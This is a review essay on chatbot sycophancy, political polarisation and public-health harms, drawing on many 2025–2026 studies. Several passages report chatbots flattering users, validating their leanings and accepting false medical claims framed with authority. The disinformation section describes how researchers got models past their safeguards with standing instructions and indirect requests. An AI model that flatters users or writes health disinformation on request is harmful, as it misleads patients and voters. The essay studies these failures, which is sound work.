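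The researchers then had 557 people play a similar game with a GPT-5.1 chatbot. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even, and everyone started with 2-4-6. When the chatbot showed random sets that satisfied the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it. When the chatbot was told to confirm the participant's guess, 8.4% found it. With an ordinary chatbot, given no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% found it, and people's confidence rose about as much as it did with openly sycophantic chatbots.

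This is good evidence that a default chatbot can mislead people through its choice of examples. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the task used number sequences, which don't involve party loyalty, and the players could not consult another source. Random evidence is also a demanding standard. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people type narrow queries into search engines and get results that match them, so a search engine might not have done much better than the chatbot.

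The argument depends heavily on step 4. A user who knew that the chatbot always chose fitting examples would still consider the two rules equally likely after seeing one. Whether sycophancy polarises people therefore depends partly on how well they allow for it.

### The case that chatbots moderate people

People do seem to allow for it, at least on average. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest money and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

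The researchers had set up the chatbot to resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT, and it was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less but did not widen it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

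One reason may be that a slanted answer still contains information. About 38% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, whereas a player in the number game might see only confirmation. The chats also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as one would expect if users learn from experience to discount flattery.

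Few of the 30 decisions were political, and people may care less about dividing $3 than about abortion. Even by a lenient standard, the gap narrowed by a statistically detectable amount in only ten of the 30 tasks, though it widened in only one. But convergence was no weaker in moral or subjective tasks than in the rest, so the result doesn't seem confined to arithmetic and forecasts.

Burn-Murdoch makes a more political argument that AI may have a moderating effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the article draws on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of American voters. Burn-Murdoch compared respondents' positions with the direction in which chatbots steered simulated conversations. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged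 them towards the centre-left, but all four drew people away from the extremes, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. They also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

UnHerd (2026) called the article's analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation, disputed the article's conclusion in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. Another limitation is that a chatbot that gives moderate answers does not necessarily make its users moderate.

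Experiments with real people show that chatbots can reduce polarisation when designed to. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans chat about one of the issues on which their views were most polarised. Chatbots that argued against participants' views made those views less extreme than a pleasant non-political chat did. Feelings towards human opponents improved more when the chatbot also acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. A chatbot's conversational style therefore seems to matter more for affective polarisation than for issue polarisation.

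In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot that supported the participant's own party and agreed with them, since most political conversations are of this kind. Affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. Compared with the baseline, a chatbot that supported the other party but agreed with the participant lowered it by 5.3 points. A chatbot that supported the participant's own party but disagreed with them lowered it by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt colder towards their own side. Participants also came to think the parties were closer on the issue, but did not change their own positions.

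*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which 3,960 people talked, or considered talking, to a chatbot that answered as a typical supporter of the other party. Ten minutes of conversation about environmental policy raised warmth towards that party by 4.3 points out of 100. The conversation also corrected some mistaken beliefs. Democrats had thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The simulated Republican was more hostile to such products than real Republicans are, but still closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses.

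In another of the studies, participants chose between talking to a real political opponent and reflecting on their own death, each for three minutes. Among those who had just talked to the chatbot about immigration, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of a control group. People find political opponents so unpleasant that the chatbot's main advantage may be that people are willing to talk to it at all.

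Conversations with chatbots do not always reduce polarisation. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 partisans argued for or against their own views, some of them with a chatbot, and the effect on their attitudes to the other side depended on how the researchers designed the dialogue.

### Further apart but less hostile

Most of these experiments measure either people's positions or their feelings. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) measured both and found opposite results for the two. The study analysed nearly seven million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

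To measure a comment's political slant, the researchers counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans had used more often in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". After the release, liberal authors sounded more liberal and conservative authors more conservative. The shift was large enough to put a typical author among the most extreme 30% of their side. To measure hostility, they used software that rates how toxic a comment is and how close its vocabulary is to the word "hate", and both ratings fell.

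Wang and colleagues attribute the divergence to sycophancy. Comments that looked machine-written tended to take the side of the post they replied to. This softened disagreements between opponents but strengthened agreement among allies, and the second effect was larger. The divergence was concentrated among people who commented less often, whose comments showed the strongest signs of LLM use. The drop in hostility was more widespread, occurring even in comments that looked human-written, perhaps because polite text encourages polite replies.

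If the findings are right, ChatGPT polarised the forum as measured by users' positions but made it less polarised as measured by their hostility. However, the study's measure of slant depends on vocabulary, and people who let an LLM polish their comments may sound more like politicians without changing their views. A polite comment can also hide strong dislike.

The evidence that LLMs wrote the comments is weaker still. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being human-written, even though three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed, so it must have misclassified a lot of human writing as machine text. Random errors do average out over millions of comments, as Wang and colleagues argue, but errors that are more common for long or formal comments would not. Although the change over time was measured without the detector, attributing it to LLMs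 largely depends on the detector's results. The study also covers only the first three months of ChatGPT, when relatively few people used it.

### From experiments to everyday use

Much of the apparent conflict between the other studies comes from which chatbot they tested, and on whom:

| Study | Chatbot | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate the user | Real, one conversation | More extreme and more certain |
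| Rathje and colleagues | GPT-4o without instructions | Real, one conversation | No significant change in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Set up to resemble consumer chatbots | Real, several short conversations | Choices closer together |
| Bisbee and colleagues | ChatGPT and Grok | Simulated | Chatbot moved towards the user |
| Burn-Murdoch | Four widely used chatbots | Simulated | Answers less extreme than the user's views |
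| Hruschka and Appel | Told to disagree | Real, one conversation | Less extreme |
| Kim and colleagues | Told to pose as a partisan | Real, one conversation | Less affective polarisation, same positions |

In the table, the clearest polarising effects on real people come from chatbots that researchers told to flatter, and the clearest moderating effects on political views come from chatbots they told to disagree or to represent the other party. Few people use chatbots with such instructions. Rathje and colleagues expected ordinary GPT-4o to make people's views more extreme but found no significant increase, and the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann modelled on consumer products brought people closer together. A single conversation with a default model therefore seems to have little polarising effect compared with using no chatbot, and may have a slight moderating one. The 2024 experiments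 on conversational search suggest that the result could be different when the comparison is with a search engine.

Developers might change the defaults and make chatbots more sycophantic if users liked it. Cheng et al. and Rathje et al. both found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to the alternatives tested. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. Rathje et al. offered a choice between agreement and opposition, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a fawning one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

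Simulated users let researchers test thousands of conversations cheaply, but the results depend on how those users behave. Bisbee and colleagues instructed theirs to debate the chatbot, try to convince it, and end the conversation with a codeword once the chatbot agreed or seemed impossible to persuade. This is a good test of whether a chatbot gives in to a determined arguer. Someone who only asks whether voter fraud is common exerts much less pressure, and may get an answer closer to the moderate ones Burn-Murdoch found.

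The effects of a single conversation may also be a poor guide to the effects of months of use. Most of the improvements that Kim and colleagues found had disappeared after a month, and most of the extra warmth in Lira Luttges and colleagues' follow-up study faded within a week. Frequent conversations might keep renewing these effects, or they might rarely be about politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing this. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group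 used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

Part of the difference arose because many participants never encountered the persuasion. 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, although the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more such conversations. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

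The chatbot in this experiment argued against its users, so the result mainly casts doubt on the idea that everyday use will make people's political views more moderate. It is also some evidence against rapid polarisation, since a chatbot can't reinforce political views that a user never mentions. The analogy is imperfect because users of a sycophantic chatbot may raise politics themselves and welcome the answer, so the chatbot doesn't need to wait for a natural opening. Someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every evening would also get far more reinforcement than the average participant got persuasion, and an average over thousands of people could easily hide a few who became much more extreme. A better test would be an eight-week trial comparing sycophantic and ordinary chatbots among people who already discuss politics with them.

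### Whether less polarisation is always better

Polarisation can make it harder for people to cooperate or agree on policy, but reducing it is not always an improvement. Kreiss and McGregor, cited by Hruschka and Appel, point out that polarisation can grow when a marginalised group demands equal rights and others resist. A chatbot that persuaded both sides to compromise would reduce polarisation by getting the group to accept less than equality. Hruschka and Appel therefore confined their experiments to positions within the range of normal democratic debate. Somebody has to decide where that range ends, and opposing sides will probably disagree.

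On factual questions, the middle position can be wrong. If one parent is sure that the MMR vaccine causes autism and another is sure that it doesn't, a chatbot could make them less polarised by convincing both that the question is open, but the second parent would then be worse informed.

Changes in how people feel about parties are similarly hard to interpret. In Kim and colleagues' study, a chatbot that shared participants' party but disagreed with them reduced affective polarisation mainly by making them like their own party less. That may be healthy for someone blindly loyal to their party, but it could also make people withdraw from politics, and feeling thermometer scores don't measure which of these happens.

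Convergence is easier to welcome when people also become more accurate, as they did on the objective questions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. If the most popular chatbots all draw people towards what Burn-Murdoch calls "moderate and expert-aligned stances", the public will benefit when the experts are right, but when they are wrong, more people will share the mistake and fewer will argue against it.

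## Harm to public health

A false answer about medicine can injure someone even if nobody else ever reads it. Surveys of AI risk tend to treat damage to public health as one harm, but LLMs could cause it in at least three ways. A chatbot could give a patient a wrong answer. Somebody could use an LLM to write health falsehoods on purpose. Or a population's beliefs about vaccines and treatments could drift over millions of conversations, none of them bad enough to attract attention. Each needs different evidence:

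| Route to harm | What has to happen | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | A person acts on a false or incomplete answer and is worse off | Worse decisions or worse health among people assigned a chatbot than among people using other sources |
| Deliberate falsehoods | An LLM writes them, they reach people, and those people would not otherwise have met anything as persuasive | Falsehoods in circulation that researchers can trace to LLMs, and a measured effect on those who saw them |
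| Slow change in beliefs | Many small influences push in the same direction | Beliefs or vaccination rates that diverge over time between chatbot users and similar non-users |

The literature review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 96 publications on how the public seeks health information from chatbots. Most rated the chatbots' answers or asked users for their opinions, and few observed what users did. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, warn that finding harmful content is only a first step, because its consequences depend on the health problem and the people involved. Their taxonomy, based on focus groups, also covers risks to human-centred care, the information ecosystem and accountability, which a count of false answers would miss.

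### Wrong answers to health questions

As with elections, the measured error rate depends heavily on the questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked five chatbots questions that tend to attract misinformation, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. One possible reason, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), is that chatbots draw on forums and social media but typically only on the 30–50% of scientific studies that are free to read.

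A year later, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) got much better results in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*. Four chatbots correctly answered between 86% (ChatGPT) and 98% (Gemini) of 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination taken from a government website. The chatbots were newer, but the test was also easier, since a chatbot that only picks an option can't add a misleading explanation.

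*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) used 14,000 questions that 9,000 people had asked in Nepali. Unsafe answers were rare, at 0.32%, or about 45 answers if that rate applies to all 14,000 questions. Fully adequate answers were also uncommon, because 84.4% of the accurate answers had some other gap.

### False claims that are already in the text

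Patients also give chatbots documents to explain. In a KFF survey in February and March 2026, 41% of people who had used AI for health information said they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. If a document contains a mistake, the chatbot may notice it or pass it on.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested this in a benchmark that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. According to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, they put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release, refers to nine leading models and more than a million prompts.) The queries contained false medical claims from three sources:

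- real hospital discharge notes, into each of which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding oesophagus
- health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written for the purpose.

Large language models accepted false medical claims about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt reports rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. The researchers also repeated each claim with ten kinds of fallacious argument. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because models have learned to associate such wording with bad arguments. Acceptance rose when the researchers added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim or that ignoring it could have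 serious consequences.

In the Mount Sinai press release, Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does. The experiment with fallacies supports this, because the claim stayed the same while the wording changed. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit is weaker support, because the claims were different. Reddit myths are popular, and many web pages refute them. The doctors had made up the false recommendations in the discharge notes, so the models' training data probably contained no refutations of them. The models also seldom accepted the false claims in the doctors' invented scenarios, which suggests that a clinical tone alone is not enough to make them accept a claim.

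GPT-4o, first released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the worst model accepted 63.6%. Some models trained for medicine did worse than general ones. The medical model MediPhi accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

Every note in the test contained an error, so 46% is not the rate at which chatbots give patients wrong advice. If one real discharge note in 200 contained a harmful mistake, a model that accepts 46% of such mistakes would pass one on in about one note in 430. A patient without a chatbot would presumably have followed the note, mistake included, so a model that catches about half of the mistakes could leave patients safer. The benchmark result is more worrying for hospitals that use LLMs to summarise records, because a doctor may read the summary instead of the original and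 a mistake can be copied from one document to the next.

Sycophancy can have a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that LLMs did not reliably resist illogical requests about drugs, including requests that led them to write medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A model's score on a test of medical facts may therefore overstate how safe it is with a user who is mistaken.

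### Good models, poor results

The best evidence on how people use medical answers from large language models comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Doctors had written ten of these, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service (NHS).

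When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among participants who used an LLM.

The transcripts show where the information was lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 91–99%, depending on the model |
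| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Roughly 26 percentage points disappeared before the model gave its suggestions, and another 34 or so between those suggestions and the participant's answer.

Much of the first loss arose because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. One public health director in the focus groups run by Zhou and colleagues had worried about this problem, saying they would not know enough "to ask the right questions". The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised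 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss occurred because participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than by picking at random.

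People's decisions about what to do matter more for public health than which conditions they can name. Someone with gallstones who goes to hospital will be treated whether or not they thought of gallstones. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time with or without an LLM, with no significant difference between groups, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The study is therefore good evidence that these models failed to help people decide, but only weak evidence that they did harm. Even perfect communication between participants and the models would have had limited benefits, because the models alone recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

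The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe their symptoms either more or less carefully. The study also ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score better on medical tests but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. Their own results give this doubt some support. When they replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Testing a health chatbot only with simulated patients would therefore have overstated how well it worked with real users.

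One possible remedy is a chatbot that asks for more details before it answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared such a chatbot with the model it was built on. They preferred the one that asked questions and rated it more helpful and better tailored to them. The study measured people's opinions of the conversation, not whether they made better decisions. Even if the questions brought out every symptom a user had left out, they would not help the user choose between a correct suggestion and two wrong ones.

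### Missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged how urgently patients needed care. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. It recommended less than emergency care in 52% of the emergencies.

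This figure attracted much attention, but it comes from only four of the 60 descriptions, which covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each description, giving 64 responses. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned asthma. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, it made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to have recognised the classic emergencies but missed those in which a patient who can still talk is getting worse. It also advised more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, though it sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

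The test had required the chatbot to answer with a single letter and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that patients don't use chatbots this way. They gave six other leading models the original descriptions in several formats. On the same four emergencies, the models recommended too little care in 17% of responses in the original format and in 50% when they could answer freely. The rate was 21% when the models got a message in a patient's own style but still had to reply with a letter.

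The scale partly explains the higher error rate for free answers. All the free answers counted as errors had told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale has no level for same-day care, so they fell into the 24–48 hour category. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their own asthma case. Three models always recommended emergency care in free text but did so at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a letter. The answer format clearly has a large effect on the results, but not in a consistent direction.

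The reply does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since the researchers had no access to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also argued that their test was lenient because it supplied cleaner information than real patients would, and the Oxford transcripts support this. But a real conversation lets the chatbot ask about a missing symptom, which the test did not allow.

Another of their findings, which does not depend on the four emergencies, concerns the banner with a crisis line number that ChatGPT Health can display. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for all 16 versions of the description, but for none of them after the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, it appeared for only four, and less reliably for patients who had a method in mind than for one who did not. *Single-turn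 emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) gave more reassuring results on missed emergencies. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies they received, but they judged only 42% and 46% of all cases correctly and on average recommended more urgent care than the patient needed.

### What one poisoning can show

A 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced his salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. DeVerna and colleagues cite the case as one of a growing number of alarming reports.

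The case shows that a person can consult a chatbot, do something very dangerous and be seriously hurt. It doesn't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also doesn't establish what the chatbot did wrong. The man's doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation. The chatbot may have recommended eating bromide, or it may have mentioned bromide in another context and the man misunderstood. It is also unknown what he would have done if he had used a search engine instead.

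Stories of benefit have the same weakness. Bean and colleagues note that patients' accounts of correctly diagnosing themselves with an LLM are now common, but these accounts don't show that successes outnumber failures.

When a drug injures someone, a doctor can file an adverse-event report, and the reports accumulate until a pattern emerges that no single doctor could have seen. DeVerna and colleagues point out that no equivalent system exists for chatbots. Only the company can see the conversation, and a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with that answer. They propose that users should have a right to their own health conversations, and that companies should report harmful exchanges to a common record. Until something like this exists, the small number of published cases is a poor guide to how common injuries are.

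ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, named the medical use of AI chatbots as the most significant health technology hazard for 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. ECRI's report lists wrong diagnoses, invented body parts and dangerous recommendations. These are errors in chatbot output, and the ranking is a judgement about risk, so neither shows how many patients were injured.

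### Falsehoods on request

Doctors who study health disinformation have long distinguished it from chatbots' accidental errors. In *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information*, Sorich, Menz and Hopkins (2024) argued that errors call for better sources and clearer expressions of uncertainty, while disinformation calls for safeguards that recognise harmful requests. Members of their Australian research group have since tested those safeguards twice, with very different results.

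The first test, published in 2025, used the companies' developer APIs. The researchers gave five models a standing instruction to answer health questions falsely, then asked each resulting chatbot ten questions twice. RT Magazine, a trade journal for respiratory therapists, reports that 88% of the answers were disinformation and that they included invented references. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 40% of the time.

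In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) ran the second test on the websites that ordinary people use. In November 2025 they sent each of six platforms 90 requests for disinformation on six health topics, 30 of them direct and 60 indirect. An answer did not count as disinformation if it included a correction or a clear disclaimer.

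| Platform and model | Direct requests | Indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 97% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 77% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 87% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 58% |

OpenAI's model produced disinformation in 100% of cases in the first test and in none in the second, but the newer model may not account for the whole drop, because the method of access also changed. A company can add filters to its own website that do not apply to developers using the API, so GPT-5.1 might have done worse with a standing instruction. Copilot's results suggest that the platform matters a lot. It ran on GPT-5, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT, and still produced disinformation in two-thirds of cases.

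Gemini would have received a perfect score from an auditor who sent only direct requests, so tests limited to such requests can miss failures. Safeguards on one subject also may not extend to another. Claude refused every health request here, but the later Claude model that Costello and colleagues tested nearly always complied with requests to argue for conspiracy theories.

Safeguards can also disappear. Modi and colleagues report that Copilot had refused all direct requests in 2023. Sorich and colleagues add that it did so in September of that year but no longer refused them all three months later. A single audit is therefore evidence only of how a platform behaved when it was tested.

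The protection that the two strict platforms provide depends on the user. Someone who wants one false article for a social media post may give up after a refusal. A propagandist can try six platforms and use the most permissive, or download a model and run it without a platform, so the weakest safeguard on the market matters more in this case than the average one.

### From production to harm

Showing that an LLM will write a falsehood is only the first step in showing that it harms public health. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, makes this point and cites one experiment that tested how readers respond. Participants read health messages formatted as tweets. They could not tell whether a person or an AI had written the false messages, and the false messages written by AI were more persuasive.

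*Generative AI and health misinformation* (Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies published between January 2023 and August 2025 and concludes that generative AI substantially increases the volume, speed and perceived credibility of health disinformation. Detection software performs poorly. Labels can make people rate false content as less accurate, but the effect depends on the context. People's willingness to share a message was only loosely related to how accurate they thought it was, so more convincing misinformation does not necessarily spread further.

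The review concludes that generative AI "transforms the health misinformation landscape", which seems a stronger claim than 15 studies of this kind can support. None of the results in its summary concerns illness, treatment or vaccination, and the reviewers themselves ask for tests in real settings.

There is better evidence that health falsehoods in general do damage. DeVerna and colleagues cite research showing that anti-vaccine content lowered vaccination and added to the burden of disease during Covid-19. This shows that false messages can lead to deaths, but people wrote most of that content, so those who spread it did not need LLMs. Easier production would increase the harm if a shortage of material had been holding propagandists back. If the limit was people's attention, a hundred more articles claiming that vaccines cause autism would mostly compete with the existing ones. LLMs seem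 more likely to make a difference where material was scarce, for example in languages with few writers willing to produce it, or in the first days of an outbreak.

The 2025 study found three chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised chatbots, that appeared to have been set up to spread health disinformation. They gave false answers to 97% of questions. The number of people who had used them is unknown.

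### Vaccination and the beliefs of a population

Chatbots can change what a population believes only if many people use them. KFF found in early 2026 that 32% of US adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), although search engines now often show AI summaries. Of those who had asked AI about physical health, 58% later consulted a doctor, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health. So about one adult in eight had asked AI about physical health and not consulted a doctor afterwards, in many cases no doubt because the question didn't require one.

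This use could help or harm public health, and most experiments on vaccination have tested whether chatbots can help. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or who were unsure whether they had. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating their child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then spent at least three minutes talking to a version of GPT-4o that encouraged vaccination and had been given their main reason for hesitating. Others spent at least three minutes reading a government leaflet, and a control group did neither.

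Compared with the control group, the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations and the leaflet raised it by 0.53. A chatbot that wrote shorter, chattier messages raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, the effect of both chatbots had disappeared, while the leaflet still had a modest effect. No group reported more vaccinations than the control group.

The trial may overstate how well the chatbots worked, because more parents dropped out during the conversations (72 in the two chatbot groups) than while reading the leaflet (9), and those who dropped out may have been the least receptive. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing answers, but such adjustments can't fully correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out.

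Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, found that people who talked to ChatGPT about flu vaccination had fewer misconceptions afterwards and supported vaccination more.

There is less evidence that LLMs can shift attitudes in the harmful direction. DeVerna and colleagues mention preliminary findings that people could exploit LLMs to cause lasting changes in attitudes to HPV vaccination. The experiments on conspiracy theories, in which chatbots raised belief about as much as they lowered it, also suggest that a chatbot instructed to argue against a vaccine would have some success. An experiment testing this could not show whether children would miss doses, because researchers would have to correct any misinformation immediately afterwards.

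All these chatbots either tried to persuade people or discussed vaccination because an experiment required it. The feared drift in beliefs would come from answers to everyday questions, and those answers are mostly accurate on vaccines. If three minutes of deliberate encouragement have no detectable effect after six weeks, an occasional misleading sentence probably won't have much lasting effect either, unless people see it repeatedly. Belief in the MMR myth also held steady between 2023 and 2026 while use of AI for health grew quickly, which counts against a large effect so far.

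An effect on vaccination too small to show up in a national poll could still do harm in one town or among the speakers of one language, because measles spreads where unvaccinated children live close together. No survey has yet followed chatbot users and similar non-users for long enough to detect such an effect.

### Compared with no advice, or worse advice

A health chatbot does additional harm only if it is worse than what people would otherwise have relied on, and it leaves them better off if it is better. Some people turn to chatbots because they have few alternatives. Among those who had used AI for health, KFF found that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In polling described by PBS, about four in ten wanted help outside normal hours, and about two in ten had felt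 ignored or dismissed by a provider.

Without a chatbot, many of these people would probably have searched the web or asked on social media. In a later KFF poll, 17% of people who use social media for health information said they do so largely because they lack a provider or can't afford one, as did a third of uninsured users. Search engines are better than social media, but Zhou and colleagues cite an older study in which only 69% of observed health searches led to a correct and useful answer.

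The Oxford study comes closest to a fair comparison because its control group also had no doctor to ask. People using 2024 chatbots were no better or worse at deciding what to do than people using the web. This weakens both the claim that chatbots harm people who lack access to care and the claim that they help them. However, the control group could use the NHS website, and all participants spoke English. People whose language has little reliable health information online might gain more from a chatbot, although chatbots are also less accurate in languages other than English.

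For people having a medical emergency, a chatbot does more good than harm only if its error rate is lower than the share of them who would have stayed at home without it. The six models in the original test format failed to recommend emergency care 17% of the time. At that rate, if 1,000 people having an emergency all asked a chatbot and followed its advice, 830 would go to hospital. If 800 would have gone anyway, 30 more people would get treatment in time, but if 900 would have gone anyway, 70 fewer would.

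The same chatbot could therefore benefit people who tend to delay seeking care and harm people who would have gone straight to hospital. Totals also don't show who is affected. If the chatbot makes mistakes equally often for both groups, then even in the favourable case, 136 of the 800 people who would have gone to hospital stay at home because of it, while 166 of the 200 who would have stayed at home now go.

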